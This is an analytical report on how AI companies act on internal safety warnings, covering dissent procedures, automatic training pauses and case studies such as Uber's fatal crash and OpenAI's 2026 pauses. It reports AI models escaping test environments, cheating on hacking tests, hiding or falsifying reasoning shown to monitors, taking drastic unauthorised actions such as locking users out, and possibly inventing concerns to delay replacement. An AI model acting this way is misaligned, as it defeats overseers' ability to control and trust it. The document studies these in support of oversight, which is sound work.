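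The reporting line can also filter warnings. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter article from July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its Vice President of Research and Safety, who reports to Mark Chen, the Chief Research Officer. This arrangement helps safety staff learn about problems early because they work closely with researchers. But a safety objection that would delay research has to pass through managers who are also responsible for getting the research done. Chen acknowledged in a memo about the change that release cycles had "come down greatly", which leaves less time to examine objections.

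In at least one case at OpenAI, a warning reached executives unfiltered, but they had the power to act on it and were also free to put the schedule first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a story by New York Times reporters, described two employees who emailed top executives months before the company's models escaped from testing. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

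David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and made a more general complaint in October. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule and wrote that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson was unusually well placed to see how the launch reports were prepared, but this is one person's account.

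### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

A few days earlier, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI had published guidelines that would give objectors considerably more power over frontier reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI called them initial guidelines while it worked on a framework to codify them. 卜 described the procedure in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, and reported that OpenAI was putting it into practice internally.

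Before a run starts or continues, the team has to write a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. For instance, the team has to look for training tasks that would let a model score well by cheating. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do during training, evaluation and internal use, so that nobody can quietly remove the evidence behind a warning.

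A colleague then looks for flaws in the safety case, independently assesses the risk, and writes up both in a **dissent report**, to which the team has to respond. The report resembles the counter-cases that Barrett and colleagues wrote against DeepMind's argument, except that it comes before the decision. Disagreeing should also take less courage when it is someone's assigned job than when they have to volunteer it.

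An assigned critic has limits, however. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more originally when someone argued a minority view they believed than when someone played devil's advocate. OpenAI should therefore let the dissenter collect objections from staff who hold them. The dissenter's effectiveness also depends on who picks them and how much time they get. A team could choose a friendly colleague, or answer a serious objection with a paragraph that does not address it.

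The safety case next goes to senior leaders, who include the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. Suppose each of three reviewers would stop half of all unsafe runs and wrongly stop 5% of safe ones. If they judge independently, individual vetoes would stop 87.5% of unsafe runs, compared with 50% under a majority vote, but they would also stop about 14% of safe runs, compared with less than 1%. That many wrongful stops is reasonable if a stop means a week of further checks, but a serious drawback if it means abandoning the run. If all three reviewers rely on the same misleading report, their vetoes provide no more protection than a single veto.

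*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the company's framework, argued for vetoes of this kind. It proposed that risky deployments require approval from each of four groups, and that each group have a "big red button" for emergencies. It suggested that such a system would have prevented the Challenger launch, where engineers could advise but had no veto.

The example supports vetoes less than it seems to. Thiokol as a company more or less had one, since Hardy had told its staff that he would not launch against their recommendation. Lund could have refused to change that recommendation, but he gave in to pressure. A veto for the engineers might have worked better, but they would have faced the same pressure. At OpenAI, the research leader and the chief scientist presumably want the run to go ahead, and a head of safety who reports to a research executive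 would be vetoing their own boss's project. The commentary concedes that such arrangements are easy to ignore if a company is not serious about them.

If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. With most other warnings, work continues unless somebody decides to stop it, so a busy or frightened manager can let a warning lapse by doing nothing.

The August procedure relied on staff to pause the work if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI allowed up to another 30 minutes to issue the alert, so even if everyone met the targets, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour, longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital's faulty code did its damage.

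By November OpenAI had tightened this further. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, the company can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

Two gaps remain in the September rule. Acknowledging an alert is much easier than investigating it, so a tired engineer could prevent the automatic pause with one click and do nothing more. The rule also depends on an alert going off. As 卜 describes it, OpenAI wants monitors that reliably catch known types of misbehaviour, which gives no assurance about unknown types.

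OpenAI holds the senior leaders in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and counts this in their performance reviews. This is meant to give training teams a personal reason to put safety first. It could backfire if leaders come to believe that a clean record matters most, because the easiest way to have fewer incidents is to classify fewer events as incidents. Judging leaders on how well they respond to incidents, and crediting them for problems their teams report, would reduce that temptation.

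The guidelines also cover warnings that arrive after approval. If staff discover something that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to verify them. After a serious incident, employees can request the original records of what the model did and samples from the misaligned model, so they don't have to rely on the investigators' summary. OpenAI says it will publish its conclusions when the investigation ends.

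### What would carry over to release

AI developers could adopt the dissent report almost unchanged. OpenAI already writes a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report before a major release, and a colleague could write a third report arguing against both. In April 2025, a dissenter who asked what the A/B test of GPT-4o could detect might have turned the testers' vague unease into the specific objection that users may like a sycophantic model.

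Letting the head of safety veto a release would require a bigger change, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive the final decision on deployment. Under the current rules, a head of safety could stop a training run but only advise against releasing the resulting model. There is some reason to leave this decision to the chief executive, who has to weigh customers, revenue and legal duties. But those commercial interests also make an independent veto useful, and a release exposes far more people to the model than training does, which is a reason for stronger checks.

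Automatic pauses are the hardest part to transfer. The developer loses time and money when a training run stops, but stopping a public model may also deprive hospitals, businesses and other customers of a service they depend on. An attacker might trigger false alarms to shut the model down. A developer could instead set up its system to turn off one risky feature, or return users to the previous model, if nobody answers an alert. It would need to prepare for this in advance, since OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the old version when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. But a developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make it work).

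OpenAI has part of what it would need for such triggers. Its governance framework requires it to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification may no longer hold. If OpenAI later has reasonable grounds to think the justification has materially weakened, it commits to reassessing the risks and, where appropriate, updating its report, but only for models under the European Union's AI Act. The training guidelines require a pause in a similar situation. Attaching a specific action to each written condition would bring the framework closer to those guidelines.

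### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had formal procedures for dissent for decades. Employees who disagree with an unsigned document can file a non-concurrence. The objection and the response to it become part of the record that the manager sees before signing.

Employees who disagree with an established agency position can file a differing professional opinion. The agency appoints a panel to examine it, with one member chosen from a list the employee proposes. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides, and the employee can appeal to a higher official. This procedure has an advantage over OpenAI's dissent report because the employee chooses the subject and people outside the original team judge the dispute.

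Its main weakness is speed. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion about newly studied earthquake faults nearby. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that important equipment could withstand shaking from those faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout. Peck may have been wrong, and he got a detailed written answer. But an AI developer might release several models in the time his case took, so it would need either a much faster panel or a rule that delays each release until the panel finishes.

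Evidence also suggests that NRC staff do not fully trust these channels. In 2016 seven of the agency's engineers, acting as private citizens, used a public petition process to press for repairs to an electrical design flaw that affected nearly all US reactors. Two years later, an internal NRC study of reprisal and chilling effects reported that some employees who had raised differing views believed their careers had suffered for it, and that fear of this discouraged others. Such reports can't establish how often managers retaliated, but staff who expect retaliation may withhold warnings whether or not it would occur.

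As a regulator, the NRC does not profit from the reactors it oversees. If its staff still fear retaliation after decades of formal protection, a written promise not to retaliate is unlikely to remove that fear at an AI company, where staff may also hold valuable shares.

### Fear after the OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, whereas employees had previously been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly.

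OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers over a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In their letter, the three denied leaking to the press and defended their contacts with outside organisations and Wang's access to an executive's email. So the dispute does not seem to be about a dismissal simply for using an internal reporting channel.

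A dismissal can deter other employees from using a channel for raising concerns. Korbak and two colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier now leads to dismissal, employees have to guess what is allowed. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, staff who do not know them cannot tell which behaviour is safe. Korbak and the two colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would take the company little effort.

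Some employees were still willing to speak up before the firings. The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, and a petition can address only what hundreds of people already know. The engineer with the untested configuration may be the only person who has noticed it. If she does not trust her managers, she may turn to an outside assessor working inside the company or rely on whistleblower law. The people deciding on the launch would then probably hear of the problem later than if she had told them herself.

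### What the published frameworks promise

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published an evaluation of twelve companies' safety frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in other safety-critical industries and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The governance criteria include whether a company encourages staff to speak up and shares information about risk. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks, so closing much of the shortfall would not require new ideas.

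An overall score says little about dissent in particular, since a company could lose most of its points for failing to set numerical limits on risk. The method also grades what companies have written. A company with a well-drafted policy and frightened staff could outscore one where people argue freely and nobody has written the rules down. And both Anthropic and OpenAI have added to their published rules since then. Their current procedures differ most in whether anyone has to answer an objection and who can stop the work:

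| | Anthropic's risk reports | OpenAI's releases | OpenAI's frontier training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can object | Staff who give feedback on the draft | Staff who get a point into the internal reports or raise a concern | A colleague who writes the dissent report |
| Must the authors answer? | No | No | Yes |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated person | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
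| What other staff can see | The report, with few or no redactions | A summary, on request | Original records after a serious incident, on request |

Anthropic's procedure is the best of the three at getting an objection to the most senior decision-makers and letting colleagues see the result. OpenAI's training guidelines are better at forcing a reply and stopping the work. A developer could combine the two because they don't conflict.

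### Warnings from the models themselves

Developers use models as monitors, so many of the alerts that reach staff come from models. A model doing other work may also notice a problem and object. In a 2026 simulation, Claude kept raising a failed safety test after a simulated chief executive had rejected the concern. An employee who did this would risk their career, whereas a model has no salary or shares to lose. But behaviour in a simulation is limited evidence about a real company, especially since models often recognise when they are being tested. A single scenario also cannot show how often a model would persist or be right.

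A model that finds evidence of wrongdoing can also act too drastically. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described tests in which the model had access to a computer's command line, was told to take initiative and found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It frequently took drastic action, which could include locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could go badly wrong if someone gave the model incomplete or misleading information. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how it wants the model to behave. In it, Anthropic encourages Claude to voice disagreement through legitimate channels but asks it to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because the company does not yet think Claude's judgement is good enough.

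Because outside disclosure is ruled out, a model's warnings have to reach decision-makers through internal channels. A model's objection is easy to ignore, since the user can close the session, rephrase the request or start a new copy that has no record of the problem. Managers may dismiss the objection as a false alarm, and sometimes they will be right. Warnings from a thousand copies of one model that read the same log count as roughly one warning. A misaligned model might also invent a concern to delay its replacement.

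The remedies for these problems are the same as those for human warnings, with a few additions. A developer could save each objection in a record that the project team cannot edit, send the serious ones to a person outside the team, and plant known faults to measure how often the model finds real problems. It would also have to check what its training rewards. If graders mark a model down whenever it objects to a task, training will teach it to object less, and the people deciding on a release could mistake the missing warnings for evidence of safety.

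## What AI developers have done with internal warnings

A warning can reach the right people and still change nothing, because they have learned to discount warnings of that kind. Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger launch. When an organisation repeatedly departs from one of its own safety norms and nothing bad happens, people come to regard the departure as normal, and anyone who objects seems to be making a fuss. The people who launched Challenger sincerely believed it was safe, unlike the managers in the more familiar explanation, who knowingly trade safety for profit.

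### Why warnings lose their force

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) combines Vaughan's work with later research on accidents and describes four mechanisms behind this drift.

Production pressure makes safety work look like delay. When a company has announced a launch date or a competitor is close behind, the burden of proof shifts to the people who want more time.

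False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well on a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version had important differences, which pilots did not know about. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

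Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators were used to fixing small anomalies with informal workarounds. They did not report these systematically, so nobody with authority could see how far practice had moved from the written procedures.

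Oversight weakens when a regulator comes to trust the company it regulates. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and a congressional investigation found that the agency's managers had overruled their own engineers.

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms operate at AI companies, which write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. But they acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence. Resignations by safety researchers and frequent changes to safety frameworks fit their theory, but they also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest tracking what prompts a company to change its rules over time. A company that is learning should change them in response to new safety information, while one that is getting used to danger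 should change them in response to its competitors' moves.

Two changes in 2026 suggest that this test will be hard to apply. OpenAI tightened its controls in August after an incident and a worrying test result, which looks like learning. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February and explained the change largely by pointing to competitors, which looks like the other pattern, but it also gave a safety argument.

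Individual cases provide more detail, but the quality of the evidence varies. Official investigators can examine logs and question witnesses. A company's own account is most believable where it embarrasses the company. Court filings may contain genuine internal documents, but one side selected them. Press reports often rely on anonymous sources.

### Uber's self-driving cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency. The main record is the US National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

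Uber already knew about several of the weaknesses involved. Its operators regularly met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained operators for this, but its software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross there. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage unless someone reported a possible problem.

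Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, raised broader concerns in an email known from press reports, starting with Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. According to Gizmodo, he sent it five days before the crash, just before he left for another job, to the head of the self-driving unit, the vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes him as writing that "cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He said that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, that some backup drivers seemed poorly trained, and that Uber rarely dismissed them for repeated infractions.

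Uber's crash records look much milder, listing 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the fatal one. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. The two counts probably cover different things, since the 37 include only cars driving themselves, while Miller may have included manual driving and minor scrapes. An executive who had seen only the lower count could easily have thought Miller was exaggerating.

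Uber kept testing, though it had already removed two protections. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself, because the radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

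On the night of the crash, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it ignored her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. When it registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming that its own sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking system avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the rest.

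The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted the pedestrian for crossing where she did, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of the testing.

Uber stopped its road tests the next day. It resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, with two operators and Volvo's braking switched on. By then it had created a safety department and given every employee a way to ask it to suspend testing. It told Fortune that the team was focused on returning to the road safely, and that its internal review had covered the information in Miller's email.

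Five days may have been too short for Uber to investigate Miller's claims, though it stopped testing within a day after someone died. The stronger criticism is that managers had known about the phone use for months and still left operators alone in the cars.

All four mechanisms seem to have played some part. Uber wanted more cars on the road, its managers seldom watched the footage they had, and Arizona did not review its testing plans. The record of past success was also less reassuring than it looked. Uber's cars had driven the same 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles driven, so 560,000 miles of ordinary driving would be expected to cause about 0.006 deaths. Even a car a hundred times as deadly would have had a slightly better than even chance of completing those trips without killing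 anyone.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the sycophantic update. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. This account comes from a Washington Post story, carried by the Sun Journal, that relied mainly on three anonymous sources. An OpenAI representative confirmed some of what they said.

Members of the safety team were worried about the testing, although they had found nothing dangerous and expected the model to pass. The company's leaders had set a launch date that left one week for the framework's tests, and had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." This was an undermining warning because it concerned the evidence rather than the model.

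OpenAI kept to the date, but it had a fallback. The representative, who worked on the preparedness team, had raised the tight timing with company leaders in April, and they had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs, arranged to have human evaluators ready in several cities, and told the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

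The fallback was a good idea because it made a warning much easier to act on. OpenAI could have withdrawn the new version and still launched something on the promised day. But the plan depended on the tests finding any serious problem within a week, and on the advisers recognising it in even less time.

The model came out on schedule. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The representative thought one week had been enough but called the timing "squeezed", and the company committed to allowing more time in future. David Robinson's complaint in October 2026 about rushing from launch to launch suggests that the problem returned or persisted.

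Nobody has publicly linked the launch version to the kind of catastrophe the tests were meant to help prevent. This does not show whether a week of testing was enough, because a safe model would have caused no catastrophe even if OpenAI had tested it badly.

### Meta's companion chatbots and teenagers

The evidence about Meta comes mostly from court filings. New Mexico's attorney general sued the company over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, and obtained internal emails and messages through the lawsuit. Some became public in January 2026, and Reuters described them. They concern the AI companions Meta was preparing in early 2024, which are chatbots with a personality that users can befriend or flirt with.

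Meta's child-safety staff raised objections while the company was still setting the rules for its AI companions. In January 2024 the head of child safety policy argued against a product that would let adults have romantic exchanges with characters under 18, and the global head of safety agreed. Staff also warned more generally that companions could have sexual conversations with minors.

According to the messages, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made the decisions. One employee wrote that he wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers and opposed romance between adults and under-age characters. But according to the summary of a February meeting, he wanted Meta to be less restrictive than staff had proposed. In March another employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing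 a decision by Zuckerberg.

The state alleges that Meta, under Zuckerberg's direction, rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable protections for children. Meta says that the attorney general selected documents to give a false picture, and that the same messages show that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Meta announced parental controls in October 2025 and said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready.

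Both sides can find support in these messages, which suggest that Zuckerberg accepted some of the staff's warnings and rejected others. The messages are mostly second-hand, because employees were describing his decisions, and the state chose which messages to file. Still, if the account of the parental controls is accurate, Zuckerberg overrode his staff. Structural secrecy cannot explain that, because the proposal had reached the top of the company, and normalization does not explain it very well either.

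### xAI

Less public evidence is available about Elon Musk's company xAI. A former safety worker sued it in 2026, but a complaint contains one side's allegations and cannot by itself establish what the company knew or why it acted as it did.

xAI's response to one problem is better documented. CNN reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, generated nonconsensual pornographic images of women and children for weeks before the team stepped in. This is a press report of a slow reaction to something that anyone could see. It does not establish whether staff had warned about the danger beforehand, which would make the delay considerably worse. xAI did not respond to CNN's questions about a wave of departures in February 2026, which Musk attributed partly to a reorganisation meant to speed up growth.

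### The dismissal of an opponent of "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister led product policy at OpenAI while the company was planning an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had opposed it and told colleagues she doubted OpenAI could keep the content away from teenagers. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had since fired her.

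According to CNN's summary of the Journal's story, OpenAI dismissed her on the grounds that she had discriminated against a male employee. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with "any issue she raised while working at the company." The only available evidence is press reports, which don't establish which account is right. The order of events is weak evidence of retaliation, because a company whose executives often disagree will sometimes dismiss one for unrelated reasons. But an employer that wanted to punish dissent would also be likely to give another reason.

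The dispute over Beiermeister's dismissal has drawn attention away from what happened to her warning. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. If that report is right, the company eventually did what she had wanted, whatever its reason for firing her. Even when a company responds well to a warning, mistreating the person who gave it can discourage others from speaking up.

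### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training is the clearest case of a developer acting on a warning, although nearly all the evidence comes from the company itself. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in in July and Astra's test results in early August.

Two employees reportedly emailed executives about weak security months before the break-in, but the executives set the concern aside and continued the tests. They later acted on an incident and a test result. This is roughly what one would expect if managers demand proof of danger, because the employees could only warn that something might go wrong, and by August something had gone wrong.

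OpenAI said that immediately after the incident it stopped its most advanced models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

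Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underlined how urgent they were. OpenAI's own framework also required it to tighten the safeguards around Astra.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the worrying results. To justify this, OpenAI described a new test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the trials, while Astra never did. The test is relevant because it targets the behaviour that had caused the trouble, but OpenAI both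 designed it and reported the result. Astra also tends to remark that it is being tested, which makes its perfect behaviour less reassuring.

It is fair to count OpenAI's pause as a case of a company acting on a warning. The finding about Astra was not public until OpenAI announced it, and the company delayed its own product to deal with it. Outside pressure probably mattered too, since the Hugging Face break-in was already public and regulators were watching. A sceptic could also say that OpenAI resumed as soon as it decently could, and whether four weeks were enough remains an open question.

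The new controls soon failed to stop a model promptly. On 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about another two and a half hours to halt the run by hand, far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI allowed for its most serious alerts.

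OpenAI responded with a broader pause than the first. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing. It also abandoned the training of the model involved and planned to start again with improvements. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the failed shutdown itself, but the episode means that its August improvements had not been sufficient.

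Anthropic also had an incident that summer. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the two companies announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections.

### Which warnings become public

These cases are not a fair sample of what developers do with warnings, because each became public for a particular reason:

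| Case | How outsiders learned of it | Main kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | A woman died, and a news site published Miller's email nine months later | Official finding on the crash, press reports on the email |
| GPT-4o's tests | Staff talked to a newspaper anonymously | Press report, partly confirmed by OpenAI |
| Meta | A state obtained internal messages | Court filing |
| xAI | A former worker sued | Court filing, with allegations only |
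| Adult mode | A newspaper reported a dismissal | Press report |
| OpenAI's pause | OpenAI announced it | Company account |

When a company heeds a warning, the public usually doesn't find out. For example, an engineer might report a gap in the tests, and her manager might delay the launch by three days so the team can fill it. Public accounts can therefore greatly exaggerate how often a company ignores warnings. A developer might receive 100 serious warnings, act on 95 and ignore five. If 60% of the ignored warnings eventually become public but only 2% of the others do, outsiders will hear of about three warnings that the developer ignored and two that it acted on. They might conclude that it ignores most warnings, when it ignores one in 20.

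The record can also make a developer look better than it is. An ignored warning also stays out of the record if it causes no visible harm and nobody leaks it, while a company has good reason to publicise a costly pause. If in the same example only 10% of ignored warnings became public, and the company announced 20% of the warnings it had acted on, the public would hear of about 19 good decisions and perhaps one bad one.

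Research on past disasters has a similar limit. Kroll and colleagues argue that before catastrophes such as Chernobyl and Bhopal, people knew about the hazards but did not act on them. That may well be true of most disasters, but investigators rarely examine organisations where people worried about a hazard and nothing happened, so these studies cannot establish how often an ignored warning leads to disaster. Barkett and colleagues say that they chose their cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases do not show how often such drift ends in failure.

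The six cases therefore show that companies sometimes go ahead despite a warning and sometimes stop because of one, but they cannot show how often each happens across the industry or how the companies rank. OpenAI appears in three of them, perhaps because it handles warnings badly, because its staff talk to reporters more, or because it publishes more about its own incidents. To estimate a rate, outsiders would need to know about all the serious warnings a developer received over some period, including those it dismissed, and what it did about each.

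### Staff fears about unreleased models

Some warnings inside AI companies now concern unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. This press report, based on unnamed sources, cannot show how widely staff share the view, because the two companies employ thousands of people and worried employees have more reason to talk.

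The sources said that internal tests had found the models difficult or impossible to control, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If that is right, it weakens one of both companies' main safeguards, since reading a model's reasoning is of little use if that reasoning is misleading. The models are clearly capable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

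Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want to keep future frontier models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Several told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits before safety.

A few researchers had already said similar things publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Huamani, two current Anthropic employees responded in agreement. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had left with a letter saying "the world is in peril". He did not give his reasons for leaving, and Anthropic told CNN that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader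 safeguards. Named critics are easier to assess than anonymous ones, but neither statement identifies a test or decision that an outsider could check.

OpenAI answered Mills by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That response is consistent with the company's two pauses, but it leaves open whether OpenAI would ever decide against releasing a finished model.

Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models. The summer's incidents support this, because models caused real damage outside the companies before their release. A developer that kept its best model to itself would reduce the risk of misuse by customers, but it would still have to control what the model did when the developer used it, and fewer outsiders would be able to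 notice a problem.

Anthropic also said that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." The delay is a concrete action, though it is hard for outsiders to verify. Anthropic did not commit to holding back in future, so the decision stays with the executives whose judgement some of their employees doubt.

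## Whether a failure to act on warnings defeats the case

Suppose a developer has ignored serious warnings, and its new model passes every test. The results would be the same whatever its managers had done with the warnings, so their record may seem irrelevant. Someone who thinks it matters can argue as follows:

1. A case for deployment relies partly on promises about conduct: the developer will monitor the model, repair faults and withdraw the model if necessary.
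2. The main evidence that a developer will keep such promises is how it has behaved before.
3. A serious warning that it ignored is evidence that it will not keep them.
4. So the case is weaker than it looked, even if every test result stands.

This is a good argument, but it supports only the conclusion that the case is weaker. Whether the case fails depends on how much of it rested on promises and how bad the record is.

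### How much of a case rests on promises

The case for releasing Astra relied on OpenAI to keep monitoring the model, to keep its advanced hacking abilities away from unvetted users, and to stop the model if something went wrong. The invented example used earlier illustrates how much such promises can matter. In that example, a system that had passed its tests had a 2.2% chance of being unsafe. If the developer would notice the fault in an unsafe system and withdraw it before it did serious harm nine times out of ten, the chance of serious harm is at most 0.22%. If the developer would do so only half the time, that upper limit rises to 1.1%, even with the same test results.

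Some cases rely much less on promises. If a model is too weak to do serious damage, it hardly matters whether its developer would withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw the model, so the case has to succeed without a promise to do so.

Test results also depend on a developer's conduct, because someone has to choose the tests, run them on the right model and report the failures. Kroll and colleagues give an example from finance, in which risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. They responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. A good result from the revised model would have been very weak evidence that the portfolio was safe. Accepting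 every test result as valid, as the argument does, therefore rather favors developers, since a company that ignores bad news may also produce less reliable tests.

### What an ignored warning proves

A developer's past conduct is the best evidence of whether it will keep promises that leave it a choice, but a test of the mechanism is better evidence of whether an automatic safeguard will work. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, people learned more about the shutdown than about whether executives listen to their staff. The developer's record still matters somewhat, because people can turn a mechanism off, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency braking.

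How much one ignored warning matters depends on how many others the developer handled well. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate for someone who starts with no idea how reliable the developer is:

chance of acting on the next warning = (warnings acted on + 1) / (all warnings + 2)

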